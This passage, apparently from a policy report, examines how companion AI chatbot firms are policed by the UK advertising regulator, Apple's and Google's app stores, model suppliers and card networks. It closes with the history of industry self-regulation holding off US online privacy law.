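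The ASA's software processed 59.6 million ads or possible ads in 2025. Checking each one by hand for ten seconds would take about a hundred years of full-time work, and the ASA could not have hired enough people to do that on its income of £12.6 million. The software can now find a small advertiser's ad even if nobody complains about it. It also lets the ASA check a whole sector after a warning, which it could not do by relying on complaints. Complaints still matter a great deal, though. The data science team identified the ads behind 68 of the 298 formal rulings the ASA published in 2025.

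The ASA reported that companies amended or removed 22,383 ads during the year as a result of its work, 34 percent fewer than in 2024. It also reported that the council enforced 96 percent of its formal investigations, against a target of 97 percent.

Although 22,383 is 0.04 percent of 59.6 million, this isn't the share of ads that break the code. The software searches for chosen topics and people review only what it flags, so ads on other subjects can go unexamined. Some of the removals also came from complaints, of which the council resolved more than 40,000. The 34 percent fall may mean that advertisers behaved better, or that the ASA ran fewer of the sweeps that remove thousands of similar ads at once.

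Ads for prescription-only medicines seem to make up nearly all of the 22,383 ads amended or withdrawn. The ASA counted only 399 for anything else, down 84 percent from 2024. If that count covers all its work, medicines account for 98 percent of the total, but it may cover only what the scanning system found, since the ASA set the goal as part of its scanning work. Medicine ads suit software unusually well. British law forbids advertising these drugs to the public, so the council need only establish what each ad is for. Ads for companion chatbots are legal, so somebody has to judge whether each one is offensive.

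If the 96 percent enforcement rate is based on the 298 published rulings, about a dozen rulings went unenforced. The performance table does not define "enforced". If it includes ads that platforms took down, the rate measures the platforms' cooperation as much as the advertisers'.

The council's sector studies come closer to measuring a true compliance rate. For one study, it collected nearly 6,000 paid online ads for alcohol and related products in early 2025, used AI models to check them against every alcohol rule, and had staff review the doubtful ones. Of these ads, 96 percent appeared to comply. But 48 percent of the ads for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

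For another study, the ASA collected 50,000 posts from 390 British influencers, people who earn money by promoting products to their followers. Staff checked a sample of the posts that software had flagged as ads. After years of guidance and a public list of offenders, 57 percent followed the rules on telling viewers that they were ads, which takes one word. A third had no disclosure at all. The compliance rate in 2021 was 35 percent, but that study covered only Instagram and the later one added TikTok, so some of the gain may come from the change in sample. Influencers resemble small chatbot firms more than breweries do, because they are numerous, work alone or in small teams, and can publish something new in minutes.

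### Six chatbots before the ASA

The ASA found ads for Linky, a companion chatbot from Skywork AI of Singapore, without receiving a complaint. In early 2024 the ASA and a consultancy, White Bullet, set up profiles posing as children and adults. They ran 14 Android games for five to ten minutes a day per profile over three months and recorded the ads. The ASA's *Online ad supply pathway of in app ads that harmfully objectify women*, which Osborne Clarke (2025) dates to 20 March 2025, describes eight ads that clearly broke the code, including two for Linky.

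Both ads appeared to a profile posing as a girl, one of them in a flight simulator rated suitable for three-year-olds. One ad introduced a virtual boyfriend as "a kidnapper and killer" and had the user ask what would happen if she enjoyed being abducted. The other showed anime women in revealing clothes, including a frightened 18-year-old prisoner pleading with an officer. Google's store rated the app "Parental Guidance", while Apple's rated it 17+.

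Skywork AI blamed an oversight in its review process. It said it had paused its British advertising and would check future ads first with software and then by hand. The ASA published this as a case study without making a formal ruling, and it didn't test whether the companies' answers were accurate.

The ASA stressed that 99.86 percent of the ads in the study did not objectify women. That figure compares eight different offending ads with 5,923 showings. At least one of the eight appeared in two games, so the true share of offending showings was somewhat higher than 0.14 percent, though still small. But two of the eight ads were for a single companion chatbot, and the council warned that AI chat apps which allow sexual content were at particular risk of breaking the rules.

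Ads for Dialogue, from Pheon Inc, drew two complaints in April 2025. In a video that ran inside a puzzle game, a young-looking character in pyjamas sat on a bed and told the viewer "I'm your AI girlfriend" and "I can be anything you need." A version on Tumblr showed a character in skimpier clothes saying the same thing. Pheon replied that the ads had run only briefly and would not return. It said its policy already required characters to be adults and fully clothed, and that it had since tightened its approvals. In August 2025 the ASA upheld both complaints, finding that the first ad portrayed someone who seemed to be under 18 in a sexual way and that the second reduced a woman to a sexual object. Moloco, the network that had served the ads, found that they violated its own policies and confirmed they were no longer running.

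A TikTok ad for SoulTalk, seen in January 2026, imitated a phone notification that read "AI assistant wants to send you a photo", with buttons marked "accept" and "decline". It also showed five AI-generated images cropped to imply sexual acts. The advertiser, Optimize Business Ltd, never responded to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA upheld the complaint, also found a breach of the rule against unreasonable delay, and referred the case to the compliance team of the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The law firm Gordons published a note on the ruling, *ASA ruling on mobile app*, in July 2026.

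Under CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures*, the team next tries to find a contact through the company's website, the register of companies or the platform that carried the ad. A firm that has already been through an investigation normally gets 24 hours to comply. After that, CAP can send the platform a takedown notice, usually without warning the advertiser again. TikTok, Google, Meta, Amazon Ads and Yahoo are among the platforms that have volunteered to act on these notices. The SoulTalk ad is therefore probably gone, but the ASA's ruling does not confirm this.

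In one of the two remaining cases, the makers of AI Persona blamed a "small independent channel" for an ad full of sexualised characters, one of them apparently a schoolgirl, and suspended their British ads. They didn't give the ASA a business address, which was itself a breach. In the other, Haikou Chengfa Technology did not reply to the ASA about a YouTube ad for its role-play app Aurai. The ASA found that the ad condoned sexual violence.

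| App | Where and when the ad appeared | Firm's answer | Evidence that it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | Two games, April 2024 | Blamed a review oversight | Firm said it had paused UK ads |
| AI Persona | Game, July 2024 | Blamed an outside channel | Firm said it had suspended UK ads; ad network sought its assurance |
| Dialogue | Game and Tumblr, April 2025 | Promised not to run the ads again | Ad network confirmed it |
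| Aurai | YouTube, November 2025 | None | Google said it had taken steps to remove it |
| SoulTalk | TikTok, January 2026 | None | None published |
| Candy AI | Facebook, May 2026 | Defended the ad, then removed it | Firm said so |

These six cases show that the council's reach depends on the companies that carry ads. Two of the six firms ignored the council. In one of those cases, the only evidence that the ad stopped came from Google, and in the other there is no evidence that it stopped. Six cases from a market of several thousand apps are too few to estimate a compliance rate, and some of the firms may not be small, since none of the rulings includes a company's size.

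Three of the six cases involved ads inside mobile games, which the scanning system may not detect. The ASA lists social media, search engines, websites and influencers among its sources but doesn't mention games, and for the Linky study it had to hire a consultancy to run the phones. Most of the chatbot cases began because one person was offended and complained. If TikTok's software shows an ad mainly to lonely young men, the people most likely to object may never see it.

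The rulings also come late. When the ASA published its study, Linky's ads were eleven months old and Dialogue's about four. An online campaign may last only a few days, so a firm often loses nothing when it is ordered not to repeat an ad.

### The ad and the conversation

The biggest limit on the ASA's work, which it accepts, is that the advertising code covers only ads. CAP's guidance for AI advertisers, the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, says the council therefore "cannot comment on the (in)actions of the AI product itself". Once EverAI has changed "control her" to "control your experiences", the girlfriend inside the app can be as obedient as before. A parent may even learn less about the product from a tamer ad. The Linky ads were unfit for a children's game partly because they reflected what the app offered.

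None of the six safety norms for companion chatbots is about advertising, so the advertising code doesn't cover most of them. A firm can ignore users who talk of suicide, skip age checks and make its characters plead with users to stay without breaking any advertising rule.

The code does cover a firm's promises, however, and since 2011 it has covered claims on the firm's own website. A false promise of encryption like Campo's would clearly be misleading advertising if it appeared in an ad to British customers. The ASA has already ruled against an AI product that made medical claims without authorisation, and CAP strongly discourages suggesting that a chatbot is suitable in a crisis. A council could therefore help with apps marketed as therapists, but only by stopping the claim.

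The ASA's legal backstop is also clearest for misleading ads. Its *Trading Standards referrals* page describes referring advertisers who persist with misleading ads to Trading Standards, the local consumer-protection services, which decide independently whether to act. All six chatbot cases, however, were about offence, harm or the sexual portrayal of apparent minors. CAP can refer a case to another regulator, but it is unclear which one would take up an offensive chatbot ad. For these firms the sanctions are mostly publicity and the loss of ad space.

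Publicity is a weak threat to an app few people know, though it would worry a well-known brand. The ASA's *Codes and rulings* pages list advertisers who persist in breaking the rules, and now include a list of mobile games that fail to disclose loot boxes. A developer with several apps can drop the one on the list, and in some cases the council cannot tell whom to name. For one of the dating-style games in the Linky study, the ASA could not identify which company was responsible when the ad ran, and the firm that later owned the game disclaimed responsibility.

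Lewis Silkin's *Brand claims not to know how an ASA upheld irresponsible ad repeatedly* describes a case in which an app removed an ad, but it later reappeared because nobody could identify the network that served it.

The ASA reported in the Linky study that many app developers operate from abroad, which makes them harder to engage and less likely to know the code. It says it doesn't depend on the advertiser alone, because networks and platforms can block an ad whether or not the advertiser responds. It is trying to extend this arrangement, and in 2025 it invited about 75 smaller platforms to express interest in joining. It also argues that the overwhelming majority of ads comply and that it takes a "zero-tolerance approach" to the small number that sexually objectify women. The record on chatbots supports the argument about platforms better than the other two, because an offending ad usually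 stops when a platform steps in, but the ASA has not measured what share of chatbot ads comply.

BBB National Programs has gone further than the ASA in one respect, because its charitable foundation has begun to bring together companies and child-safety specialists to discuss standards for the chatbots themselves. The foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation (CISR), is doing this through its *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*.

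Without changing its remit, the ASA might also apply its reasoning on loot boxes to companion apps, requiring an app's store page to state that the character remembers what users tell it, allows sexual role-play or messages people who have stopped using it. Software could check thousands of pages for such statements far more easily than it can judge whether a video is offensive. If a developer abroad ignored the requirement, though, the ASA would need Apple or Google to act on the listing.

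## Do app stores make chatbot developers follow store rules?

Ukie could only ask the app stores to delist a game, and the ASA needs the stores' help when a developer abroad ignores it. The stores can enforce their own rules themselves. Apple and Google each write those rules alone, and every developer must accept them before selling an app through the store, whereas a developer can avoid a trade body's rules by not joining. A developer who breaks a store's rules can lose every customer who comes through that store.

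But the threat of delisting deters only if the store catches offenders and they can't easily return.

### From submission to removal

A developer sends Apple the app, a description, screenshots, answers to an age-rating questionnaire and, if the app needs an account, a login for reviewers. According to Apple's *App Review*, the company checks every new app and every update, and reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. More than 40 percent of unresolved problems involve incompleteness, such as crashes and placeholder text.

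Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in June 2026 that developers were making "well over 1,000 submissions to the App Store every hour", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. That is at least 24,000 a day. If 1,000 reviewers each worked eight hours every day, they could spend 20 minutes on each submission. That is enough time to see whether a chatbot opens and takes payment, but a tester may need thousands of conversations to catch a rare bad reply.

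Google asks AI developers for more evidence. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, August 2026) tells developers to give reviewers accounts that open every AI feature, including paid ones, and advises them to keep records showing that the model they use refuses requests for fake nude images. Google says it tests apps repeatedly after approval and has reviewed "thousands of apps" for this kind of abuse, but it hasn't published how many failed.

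Each new version of an app goes through review, but changes on the developer's server do not. Apple tries to cover this gap with a rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", which it moved into its own guideline, 2.5.19, in October 2026. The rule plainly covers hiding an image generator from reviewers. It is less clear whether it covers rewriting a character's prompt or switching to a cheaper model, and Apple could not detect either change from the app file.

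The store then relies largely on complaints. Anyone can report an app to Apple, and Google gives some outside groups a direct reporting channel through its Priority Flagger Program. Reports made with the button inside a chatbot app go to the developer instead, and if the developer ignores them, the store may never hear of the problem.

For most breaches, Apple notifies the developer and removes the app if the developer doesn't fix the problem. Developers who try to cheat the review process can lose their account and every app they sell through it. Developers can appeal a rejection to Apple's App Review Board once per submission. Those who have lost an account can send Apple a written plan for improvement and ask to return.

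The process can also punish the wrong people. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review and wrote many of its rules, keeping them vague so that "bad actors" couldn't exploit loopholes. He now objects that reviewers can expel a developer without saying which app or behaviour was at fault. In his time a separate fraud team made those decisions, but since about the middle of 2026 he has seen App Review make them. He says the developer of one AI photo app did none of the things listed in Apple's notice. Shoemaker is one critic, and Apple's side of that case isn't public. But a developer who can't tell what it did wrong can't learn to comply, and a small firm is least likely to get an explanation.

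### What the rules ask of a chatbot

Apple began to treat AI chat as adult material in early 2023. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) reports that the email company Blix complained that Apple required a 17+ rating for its AI feature but not for similar apps. Microsoft's Bing, which had just added a chatbot, was rated 17+ in Apple's store but not in Google's.

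Most of Apple's requirements for chatbots come from rules it wrote for other products. The 6 February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bans pornography, including "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities", so the ban covers text as well as pictures. An app that offers chatbots running outside the app file must filter objectionable material, let users report it and respond in good time. It must also limit access by underage users, but Apple accepts an age restriction based on "verified or declared age", so an app can comply even if a child makes up a birth date.

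Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026 and now names AI apps in guideline 1.2, its rule on user-made content. The rule covers apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content", including "social media, user-generated content platforms, and AI content creation apps." Developers must remove prohibited content, and those who don't fix a problem after notice risk their place in the store. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, compared this text with Apple's summary, in which apps must "proactively prevent and remove" intimate images made without consent. The rule itself mentions such images only as one of the "particular challenges" these apps present, and the four safeguards that follow are nearly the same as before.

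Many companion apps also let users publish characters for others to talk to. Apple treats "creator content" as user-generated, so the developer has to moderate it. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* dates to 13 November 2025 a further requirement that apps built on such content let users identify anything that exceeds the app's age rating and, again, use verified or declared age to keep minors from accessing it.

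The same revision added a rule that developers must disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Small chatbot firms that rent their models send every message to another company, so nearly all of them should be asking users for permission, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

Some of Apple's general rules could cover manipulative engagement. Apps may not use push notifications for marketing unless users opt in, or to send sensitive personal information. A notification worded like Campo's emails to inactive users would arguably break both parts of this rule, but the rule doesn't apply to Campo's emails because he sends them from a website.

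Apple's February guidelines do not require a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine or to refer a suicidal user to help, although Apple may reject an app that risks physical harm. According to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), Apple added a requirement in June 2026 that developers provide age-appropriate experiences.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy is more direct and applies to any app in which talking to a chatbot is "a central feature". Developers must prevent the chatbot from generating content that Google prohibits elsewhere, such as sexual exploitation of children, and must let users report offensive output inside the app. In its guidance, Google makes developers responsible for what their apps generate, so a small firm can't blame its model supplier. Aquino likewise warns against relying only on a model's own safety filters.

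### Apple's new age bands

Apple's old age ratings were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. On newer systems it uses five bands, and the developer's answers to a questionnaire determine which one an app gets. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* sets out what triggers each. The entries that matter most for a companion chatbot are these:

| Rating | Content or features that lead to it |
|---|---|
| 4+ | User-made content, chat between users |
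| 9+ | Health and wellness topics, infrequent suggestive themes |
| 13+ | Infrequent sexual content, infrequent medical information |
| 16+ | Frequent suggestive themes, frequent medical information |
| 18+ | Frequent sexual content, a romantic or sexual virtual companion |
| Not allowed in the store | Graphic sexual content |

Apple's definition of "sexual content" includes "erotic or sensual dialog". A developer whose chatbot only occasionally produced such dialogue could therefore answer honestly and receive a 13+ rating. 9to5Mac reports that developers must include chatbot output when they estimate how often sensitive content appears. But how often a chatbot talks about sex depends on who is using it.

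The romantic companion question is new and removes most of that guesswork. Levytam (2026) reported it on 3 November 2026 in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*. Apple added it to the questionnaire on 16 November, according to a set of developer notices headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Every developer must answer it by 12 January 2027. The question covers a lasting character that engages the user in "sexual or romantic exchanges, whether scripted or generated", and answering yes gives the app a minimum rating of 18+.

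Apple now rates apps on what they are built to do, as PEGI does with random items, but its 18+ rule is narrow. A chatbot that plays a devoted best friend, remembers everything and begs the user to stay doesn't need an 18+ rating unless the exchanges turn romantic or sexual. New York's S9051B, by contrast, bars firms from implying any personal relationship with a minor. Apple also still relies on developers' own answers, and a developer who answers honestly loses teenage customers.

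Apple's age-rating bands differ by country where the law requires it. In Brazil, a romantic companion chatbot gets an A18 rating, and a developer who thinks this is too strict can ask the Ministry of Justice for an official rating.

### Apps that make fake nude images

The best-documented test of the stores' enforcement involves "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Both stores prohibit these apps, which, like companion chatbots, are cheap to build on someone else's AI and easy to relaunch.

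In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found dozens of nudify apps in Apple's store. Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, reports that in April the group found Apple's search suggestions and advertisements leading people to such apps. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, cites a count from earlier that year of about 38 such apps across the two stores, with 483 million downloads in total. Many of them could be found by searching for them by name.

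Other developers hid rule-breaking features more carefully. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, examined an Android app that appeared to offer hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it from the ordinary store page got a photo editor, but some who came through an advertisement on Meta's platforms got a second interface that made sexual images. At each download, the app contacted a server that determined which version to show.

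The researchers then used the apps' website settings to trace related products and found 444 linked app records, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store, together about 11 percent of the total. The stores deserve some credit for the low share, though developers may have withdrawn some of the apps themselves. But the network had been publishing for about a year, at times dozens of apps a week, so it could lose most of them and still operate.

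Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED, which published the investigation, sent it the relevant web domains. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the web content the apps loaded. Google had removed most of the apps in question from its store before WIRED asked, and did not comment. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

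Apple's explanation doesn't fully fit the mechanism that AI Forensics described. If a server decides at each download what a user sees, a reviewer could install the app a month after approval and still find a harmless photo editor. Testing again after approval, as Google does, would work only if the testers also reached the app through the ads. A companion chatbot could use the same trick to show reviewers a non-sexual character.

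Apple reported that in the previous year it had stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those figures reflect Apple's enforcement effort, but they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many offending apps got through. Tsai argues that App Review can police deceptive apps only after the fact, and the evidence on nudify apps largely supports him.

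### Ratings, privacy labels and companion apps

Outside audits have also found many errors in the stores' labels. In December 2024 two American child-safety groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether, published *Rotten Ratings*, based on a day spent examining about 800 apps in Apple's store. They judged that more than 200 of those rated 12+ or lower had content or features unsuitable for children. The groups searched categories they already considered risky and decided for themselves what was unsuitable, so their results can't be used to estimate the share of misrated apps in the whole store. Apple announced its finer age bands two months later, though the report may not have prompted them.

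For *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the privacy labels of 40 of the most popular apps on Google Play with the companies' privacy policies. Developers fill in these labels themselves, and Mozilla found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent of the apps. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while a label describes one app. That probably explains some of the mismatches, but most users have only these two documents to rely on.

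Neither audit covered companion chatbots as a group, and no study has reported what share of rule-breaking companion apps the stores remove or re-rate. Individual cases suggest that the stores are lenient. In July 2025 the Grok app added Ani, a flirtatious anime character who would undress to her lingerie, while Apple still rated the app 12+. In January 2026, after Grok had generated sexual images of real people, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove it and X from their stores, but both apps stayed. Google gave Linky a milder rating than Apple did, and Apple did not delist games that hid their loot box odds.

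Some of the app listings that Brigham and colleagues collected disappeared during their study, but small developers often abandon apps, so the share that disappeared doesn't show how often stores enforce their rules.

### Why stores hold back

Apple and Google earn a commission on what users spend inside apps. Apple's standard rate has long been 30 percent, with 15 percent for many small developers. In October 2026, Apple cut the standard rate to 26 percent in Taiwan. If all of the $162.8 million that people spent on romantic and adult AI apps in the first half of 2026 passed through the stores, a commission of 15 to 30 percent would be $24 million to $49 million.

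That is a conflict of interest, but a small one for companies of this size. Apple's services business, which includes the App Store, takes in more than $100 billion a year. The cost of checking probably explains most lapses better. A store gains almost nothing from examining an app with 400 users, and if it removes a popular one, it faces angry customers and perhaps a lawsuit. Stores are most likely to act when a newspaper or legislator is asking questions, as Apple did after WIRED sent it the domains.

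Many companion chatbots don't need a store at all. Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet." It also notes that apps with graphic sexual content, which it won't sell, may appear on websites or in alternative app marketplaces. The European Union and Japan allow such marketplaces on iPhones. Apple's strictest rule therefore moves the most explicit chatbots to places where Apple doesn't check ages. Children are less likely to come across them there, but the chatbots are no safer for those who do.

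### Laws that make stores check age

Some American states have passed laws requiring app stores to do the age checks that small developers avoid. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within a few months. The Texas law, SB 2420, requires a store to use a commercially reasonable method to establish the age of anyone who opens an account. The store must also place the user in one of four age groups, get a parent's consent for each download or purchase by a minor, and tell the developer the user's age group.

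Trade groups and students challenged the Texas law in federal court. On 23 December 2025, nine days before it was to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to a law requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door. His order was preliminary, and whether Texas can enforce the law depends on the state's appeal.

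California chose a lighter design that may be easier to defend in court. Starting in January 2027, its Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, will require a phone's operating system to collect the user's age during account setup and to give apps the user's age range when they request it. The law doesn't require identity documents or a parent's consent for each download. But a child whose account is set up with a false adult age will count as an adult.

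A signal like this makes age checks cheaper for a small chatbot firm. Fancsiki feared that an age check would drive away his users, but with this signal the check would happen before they reached his app. It would cost him little, and he would have no face scans to protect. Apple already offers a version through its Declared Age Range tool, which lets an app request a user's age range from the phone.

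The signal also makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance of a user's age, for example after leaving sexual role-play on for a user marked as 14. California treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. However, app stores send no signal to companion sites opened in a browser, so these laws could send still more teenagers to the web.

### Model suppliers

A small firm that rents its model depends on the supplier for every reply. Because the supplier processes the conversations, it could in principle detect violations automatically, and much sooner than an app store that checks the app only occasionally. It could also refuse service to chatbot websites, which app stores don't control.

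The large suppliers' rules cover some norms that the stores' rules leave out. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits exposing minors to sexual content or graphic self-harm, and prohibits sexual role-play involving them. Anthropic bans sexually explicit output, requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and expects companies that serve minors to add further safeguards.

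The clearest example of enforcement involved Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*. In long conversations, Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual kinks. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and the company stopped selling the bear. FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it called a week of review and testing.

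The suspension got a small company's attention within days, which the ASA has rarely managed to do. But a consumer group found the problem, even though the conversations had been passing through OpenAI's model. A model supplier sees the text of a conversation but usually can't tell whether the user is a child or an adult. It may also have promised business customers that it won't keep their data.

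A firm that loses one supplier can switch to another, or to an open-weight model. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies. Its licence may forbid some uses, but to enforce it the company would have to find the offender and go to court. Hobbyists can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the result, as they had done with some of the models that OpenCharacter's users plugged in. The suppliers' rules therefore bind firms that want the best commercial models, but the firms selling the most explicit characters have the most reason to leave those suppliers.

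The company that rents out the computers could still refuse to serve a firm running its own model. But it sees less than a model supplier does, because it may know only that the customer is running some software.

### Card networks

Nearly every companion chatbot that charges its users, including those on the open web, needs card payments. Visa and Mastercard influence these firms indirectly, by setting rules for banks and payment processors, which must make their customers comply or drop them.

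Since October 2021 Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to certify that the sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in the content, review it before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. These rules suit websites that publish films of real people. A text chatbot has no performers to identify, and it generates its replies while the customer waits, so nobody can review them first. The rules also don't address how a character responds to talk of suicide or whether it pleads with users to stay.

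The card networks' power is clearest in the case of Pornhub. In December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse on the site. Within a week both networks had blocked their cards there, and a few days later Pornhub deleted every video from unverified users, more than half of its library. No app store or advertising council has produced so large a change so quickly. But Pornhub was a large business with a reputation to protect, and the networks acted only after a national newspaper drew attention to it.

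Civitai is a site where people share AI image models, many of them for making sexual images. In 2025 it tightened its content rules under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still dropped it that May, objecting to AI-generated explicit material. Civitai then banned content depicting real people and stayed online by accepting other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

Pressure from payment companies can also affect lawful products. In July 2025, after a campaign group complained to payment companies about violent sexual games, the game shop itch.io hid all of its adult titles from search, including ones that nobody had complained about. The developers had no clear place to appeal, because itch.io blamed its payment processors and Mastercard denied that it had asked shops to restrict lawful games.

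## When does self-regulation keep stronger rules away?

A self-regulation scheme that barely changes how companies behave can still benefit them greatly if it keeps a law from passing. Pre-emption is the blocking of stronger or later rules, either by a law that overrides another, which is the legal sense of the word, or by an industry promise that leads legislators to wait. It is too early to know whether attempts to hold off chatbot laws will succeed. In the late 1990s, though, American companies offered to regulate online privacy themselves in place of a law, and the outcome of that effort is known.

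### Four ways to hold off a law

The simplest way for an industry to keep stronger rules away is to promise to regulate itself. Legislators have little time and know less about a product than the companies selling it, so an offer to fix the problem quickly and at no public cost is attractive, especially if they can always pass a law later. Britain chose self-regulation for loot boxes in July 2022, and in December 2026 its government was still only considering a law. Even an honest promise can cause this delay, because legislators wait through the months when the scandal is fresh.

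A company that expects a law anyway may prefer to help write it. The definitions matter most, such as what counts as a companion chatbot or when a firm "knows" that a user is a child. A bill can include every safety norm and still leave out much of the market through one narrow definition. Once it passes, critics struggle to reopen the subject because legislators think they have dealt with it.

A weak national rule can also override stronger local ones. In the United States, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A low ceiling can leave the public with less protection than no federal law, because it cancels stricter state rules and leaves what they covered to companies' own standards.

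A company with a self-regulation badge can point to it when a parent, journalist or judge asks what it is doing about safety. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, seems to have reassured investors even though its members cut their toxic releases no faster than other firms did.

### Telling a shield from an honest failure

Plenty of sincere self-regulation schemes fail. Most schemes, sincere or not, begin under threat of stronger rules, so their timing is weak evidence of sincerity. For example, the American video game industry set up its ratings board within a year of a hostile Senate hearing, and shops later enforced its ratings better than cinemas or music sellers enforced theirs.

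An industry's response after someone measures its scheme is better evidence. The chemical distributors' association expelled companies that refused audits, and game retailers paid for undercover visits to their own shops. Ukie disputed the study that found widespread breaches of its loot box principles, though it later agreed to lead a new plan.

How a trade body lobbies is another clue to its motives. A trade body that wants its code to work has a reason to welcome a legal backstop, which would prevent outsiders from free riding. If it campaigns against any backstop after a bad result, it is probably protecting its members from stronger rules, although it may have honest objections to a particular bill. It also matters whether the scheme continues after the threat of legislation has passed. American shops kept refusing to sell violent games to children after the Supreme Court struck down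 California's ban.

### Online privacy, 1997 to 2014

In the 1990s websites began recording visitors' names, addresses and habits, and no general federal law limited what they could do with them. The FTC could sue a company for deceiving customers, but it couldn't require websites to have privacy policies. In March 1998 its staff examined more than 1,400 sites. In the main sample of 674 commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent told visitors anything about how they used it.

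In *Privacy Online* (1998), the FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's data, which Congress passed that October. It gave the industry more time to regulate itself on adults' data. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told a House subcommittee in July that new government powers would be appropriate unless companies had effective programmes in place by the end of the year.

About 50 companies and trade associations quickly formed the Online Privacy Alliance, which published guidelines but left enforcement to others. TRUSTe, a non-profit launched in 1997, licensed a seal to websites that posted a privacy policy and agreed to follow it. In March 1999 the Better Business Bureaus opened a rival seal programme, BBBOnLine. Either body could withdraw its seal, but neither had power over websites that had never applied for one.

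Mary Culnan of Georgetown University surveyed 361 busy sites that spring, and the FTC did its own count again in early 2000.

| Survey | Sites with any privacy notice | Sites meeting a fuller standard |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 14% | 2% |
| Georgetown, 1999 | 66% | about 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 88% | 20% |

In the 1998 survey, the fuller standard was a comprehensive privacy policy. In the later surveys, a site had to give notice, offer some choice over the use of data, let people see their data and say something about security. In 2000 the FTC counted a site even if it did these things only in part.

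The first column exaggerates the improvement, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites in general and the later ones covered busier sites. Among the most popular sites, the share with a notice still rose substantially, from 71 percent in 1998 to 100 percent in 2000. But posting a notice is the easiest of these norms to meet, and a company can do so while truthfully disclosing that it sells everything it collects.

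The FTC's advice changed with each survey. In July 1999 it told Congress that legislation was "not appropriate at this time", although only about a tenth of sites met the fuller standard. In May 2000, when only 8 percent of the sites in its main sample displayed a privacy seal, it voted 3–2 to ask for a general privacy law. Congress didn't act. In October 2001, 17 months after the vote, a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for legislation and promised more enforcement of existing law.

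Most of the programmes faded once the threat of regulation had gone. The Individual Reference Services Group, whose members sold people's personal details, closed in 2001, saying a new financial privacy law had made it unnecessary. The Network Advertising Initiative, which represented companies that tracked people across websites, shrank to a few members before it revived. BBBOnLine ended its privacy seal programme in 2008.

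TRUSTe survived by becoming a for-profit company. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* used a security firm's ratings to class 5.4 percent of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of other sites. BBBOnLine, which screened applicants more strictly, didn't have this problem. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

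Self-regulation did some good, because once a site had posted a policy, the FTC could sue it for violating that policy, as it did with the web host GeoCities in 1998. But a scheme that weakens when the threat of regulation does looks more like a way to avoid rules than a sincere attempt to self-regulate. The effect on the law is harder to judge. In 2000 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation wasn't enough, and Congress still passed nothing, so the companies' promise can't be the only reason there was no law. The promise probably mattered most in 1999, when the FTC had already won a law for children and chose to wait before seeking broader rules. When it stopped waiting, it had less than a year before a new administration took office.

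A quarter of a century later, Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law. California passed one in 2018, after a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures to put a stricter measure before voters. He withdrew the measure in return for the legislature passing the law.

### When waiting is a fair bargain

Legislators sometimes have good reason to wait. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models self-regulation as a game. An industry first decides how much to restrain itself. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result is a mandatory standard.

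In a simplified form, the public will campaign only if

B(M) − K > B(V)

where B(M) is the value to the public of the mandatory standard it expects to win, K is the cost of the campaign, and B(V) is the value of what the industry does voluntarily. An industry that wants to avoid the law needs to offer just enough to make the two sides equal.

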